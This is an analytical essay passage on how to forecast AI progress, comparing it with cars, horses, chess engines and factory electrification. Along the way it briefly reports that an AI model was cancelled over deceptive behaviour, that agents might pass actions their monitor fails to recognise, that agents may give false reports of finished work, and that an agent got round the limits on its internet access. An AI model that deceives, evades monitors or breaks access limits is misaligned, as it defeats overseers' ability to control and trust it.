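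One reply is that companies can also measure conduct, and outsiders can then extrapolate from it as they do from speed or price. Anthropic has published some such figures. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company screens every action its research agents propose, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That comes to over 21,000 blocked actions.

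A few years of such figures would be valuable but harder to interpret than crash statistics. Witnesses rarely miss a crash, whereas someone who reads a false report of finished work may believe it. If the share of blocked actions halved, the agents might be behaving better, or they might have found actions that the monitor didn't recognise as dangerous. An outsider couldn't tell which without knowing how the monitor worked. Even the builder's knowledge is limited. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still has to find out what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it plans to reuse the same base model and reward better behaviour in later training.

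### AI that helps to build AI

AI models now do a good deal of AI research, whereas engines did not design engines. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic describes Claude as "leading" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

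Anthropic measured this itself, largely using Claude. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had done each kind of task. A separate Claude model graded the result, so the grades might well be biased in Claude's favor.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude had cut the time for that share to zero and changed nothing else, the whole would take 74% as long and progress would be 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but other steps may limit it. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

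Older technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design chips, without making progress in either run away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asked how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

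(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better methods on AI capability)

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, the feedback still helps, but progress slows down unless people or computers are added from outside.

Their estimates imply that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index of test results. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort must also double each time to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

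Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by just under half instead of doubling it. The engineers are probably exaggerating, and research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

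This is useful evidence that the loop had not yet taken off, but it depends on very uncertain numbers. The calculation assumes that better methods make training three times as efficient every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, of ten times a year. With that figure and no other change, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. The effect may also have grown recently without changing the average. If the first 12 points doubled the engineers' productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

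Such an acceleration might be brief or narrow. AI does best at problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed before that source of progress runs out. AI could also become much better at improving its own methods without improving as much at nursing or management. A forecaster who watched only AI research would then overestimate AI's effect on the economy.

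Forecasting AI requires more inside knowledge than forecasting vehicles, but mainly about how AI companies do research. It would help to know how much they spend on AI researchers and experiments, and which steps of the research still need a person. Knowing how the models work inside would help much less. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and notes that nearly all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

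### Horses and workers

The car took over one kind of work, pulling people and goods along roads, and it still needed a driver. AI might take over work in general. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, compared people's position to that of horses in his December 2025 essay "Horses". He wrote that engines improved steadily, by about 20% a decade for two centuries after 1700, and that for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then engines suddenly became as good as horses, and between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

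Jones's second example is chess, in which programs have gained about 50 rating points a year. The standard rating formula shows why this steady gain can feel sudden. A player rated 250 points above a program can expect to take 81% of the points in a match. Ten years later, when the program has gained 500 points, the same player can expect only 19%. Jones gives a faster reversal, in which a grandmaster goes from winning 90% of games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% in 2010. By the formula, that would take about 15 years at 50 points a year.

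Jones's third example is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, staff were answering about 80% fewer questions, while Claude was answering 30,000 a month. This happened very quickly, but Claude took over a task rather than a whole job, and most of the questions it answered were ones nobody had previously asked his group.

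Jones also makes the decline of horses look faster than it was. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 19 million in 1930, just under 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960. That decline of nearly 90% took about forty years, although cars had replaced horses on the streets much sooner. Farms took longer partly because early tractors could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1924 manufacturers began selling tractors that could do both, which allowed farmers to do without horses.

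This fits one of the reasons economists give for expecting workers to do better than horses. When a machine does most of a job, the remaining tasks often become more valuable, as David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2015. A bookkeeper who no longer has to add columns can spend the time advising clients. People can also learn new tasks, which horses mostly couldn't. Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes a similar surprise, in which people have expected better communications to reduce travel for about two centuries, but the two have grown together. Such growth can end, though, as it did for horses when later machines took away the work that railways had given them for decades.

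In 2015 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee added some reasons why the comparison fails that have little to do with production. People want certain things, such as care or live performance, from other people. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines and vote to tax them.

Another reply relies on comparative advantage, which the economist Noah Smith applied to AI in 2024. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 60 reports or answer 600 calls, while a worker can write one report or answer 20 calls. The system is better at both. But if the worker takes 20 calls, she frees two minutes of the system's time, enough to write two reports. So it is worth employing her to take calls as long as there is too little computing power to do everything.

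If a computer can do an hour of a worker's work in two minutes, an employer will pay her no more per hour than two minutes of computing would cost. She can earn up to $20 an hour if computing costs $600 an hour, but only ten cents if it costs $3. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but eventually that wage no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

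Jones's argument is strongest if AI learns the last tasks in most jobs and computing is cheap, and the economists' replies are strongest if either condition fails. Engineers can help predict whether the first condition will be met, just as someone who understood row crops could have said when tractors would replace farm horses. Knowing how a model works would not settle the rest, which depends on the price of computing, what people will pay other people to do, and who owns the machines.

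### Factory motors and the pauses of 2026

Some people deny that AI needs a new kind of forecast. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects, but they think those effects will arrive slowly. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people then change how they work to use the products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

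Their best precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with a single large electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings and new working methods. Electric motors drove about 5% of American factory machinery in 1900, measured by power, and just over half in 1920. By Fisher and Pry's formula, those figures imply that the rise from 10% to 90% would take 29 years, about twice as long as cars took to replace horses outside farming. An electrical engineer had no special insight into the delay, though a factory manager might have had some.

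Critics reply that AI can spread without new buildings. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", Scott Alexander and others behind *AI 2027* argued that many workers take up chatbots on their own, before their employers reorganise. Anthropic's index supports them in one respect, since the rise it recorded, from under 1% to 26% in six months, was far faster than the electrification of factories. But Anthropic builds the product and employs experts in using it, so it can adopt it unusually easily. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argues in Import AI (2026) that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as far as he expects.

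Much of the disagreement is about whether that "if" will come true. In a joint essay in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger kind, able to do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about whether it would come soon, and we can't learn that from a study of factories.

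Developers can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. Anthropic, its closest rival, at first chose differently. In mid-August it was insisting that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. In September OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access.

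By then the heads of both companies were calling for a slower pace. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Cunningham and colleagues note that opposition from residents had already led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A short pause barely changes a forecast. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, two weeks without progress leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, far less than the uncertainty in any of the measures. A year-long halt would leave it at an eighth of what it would have been. Forecasting dates several years ahead therefore requires judging whether companies or governments will ever stop for that long, and whether their competitors will stop with them. IFP, an American policy institute,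 proposes tying such decisions to a specified threshold of risk. If automated AI research passed it, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky research to other work, such as new applications.

Politics affected vehicles too, but the complaints about sonic booms that limited Concorde's routes were public years beforehand. The pauses of 2026 were harder for outsiders to predict, because they followed from how agents had behaved inside the companies. Somebody who knew in June what those agents were doing in tests would probably have had a better chance of predicting the pauses than somebody who knew only the politics.
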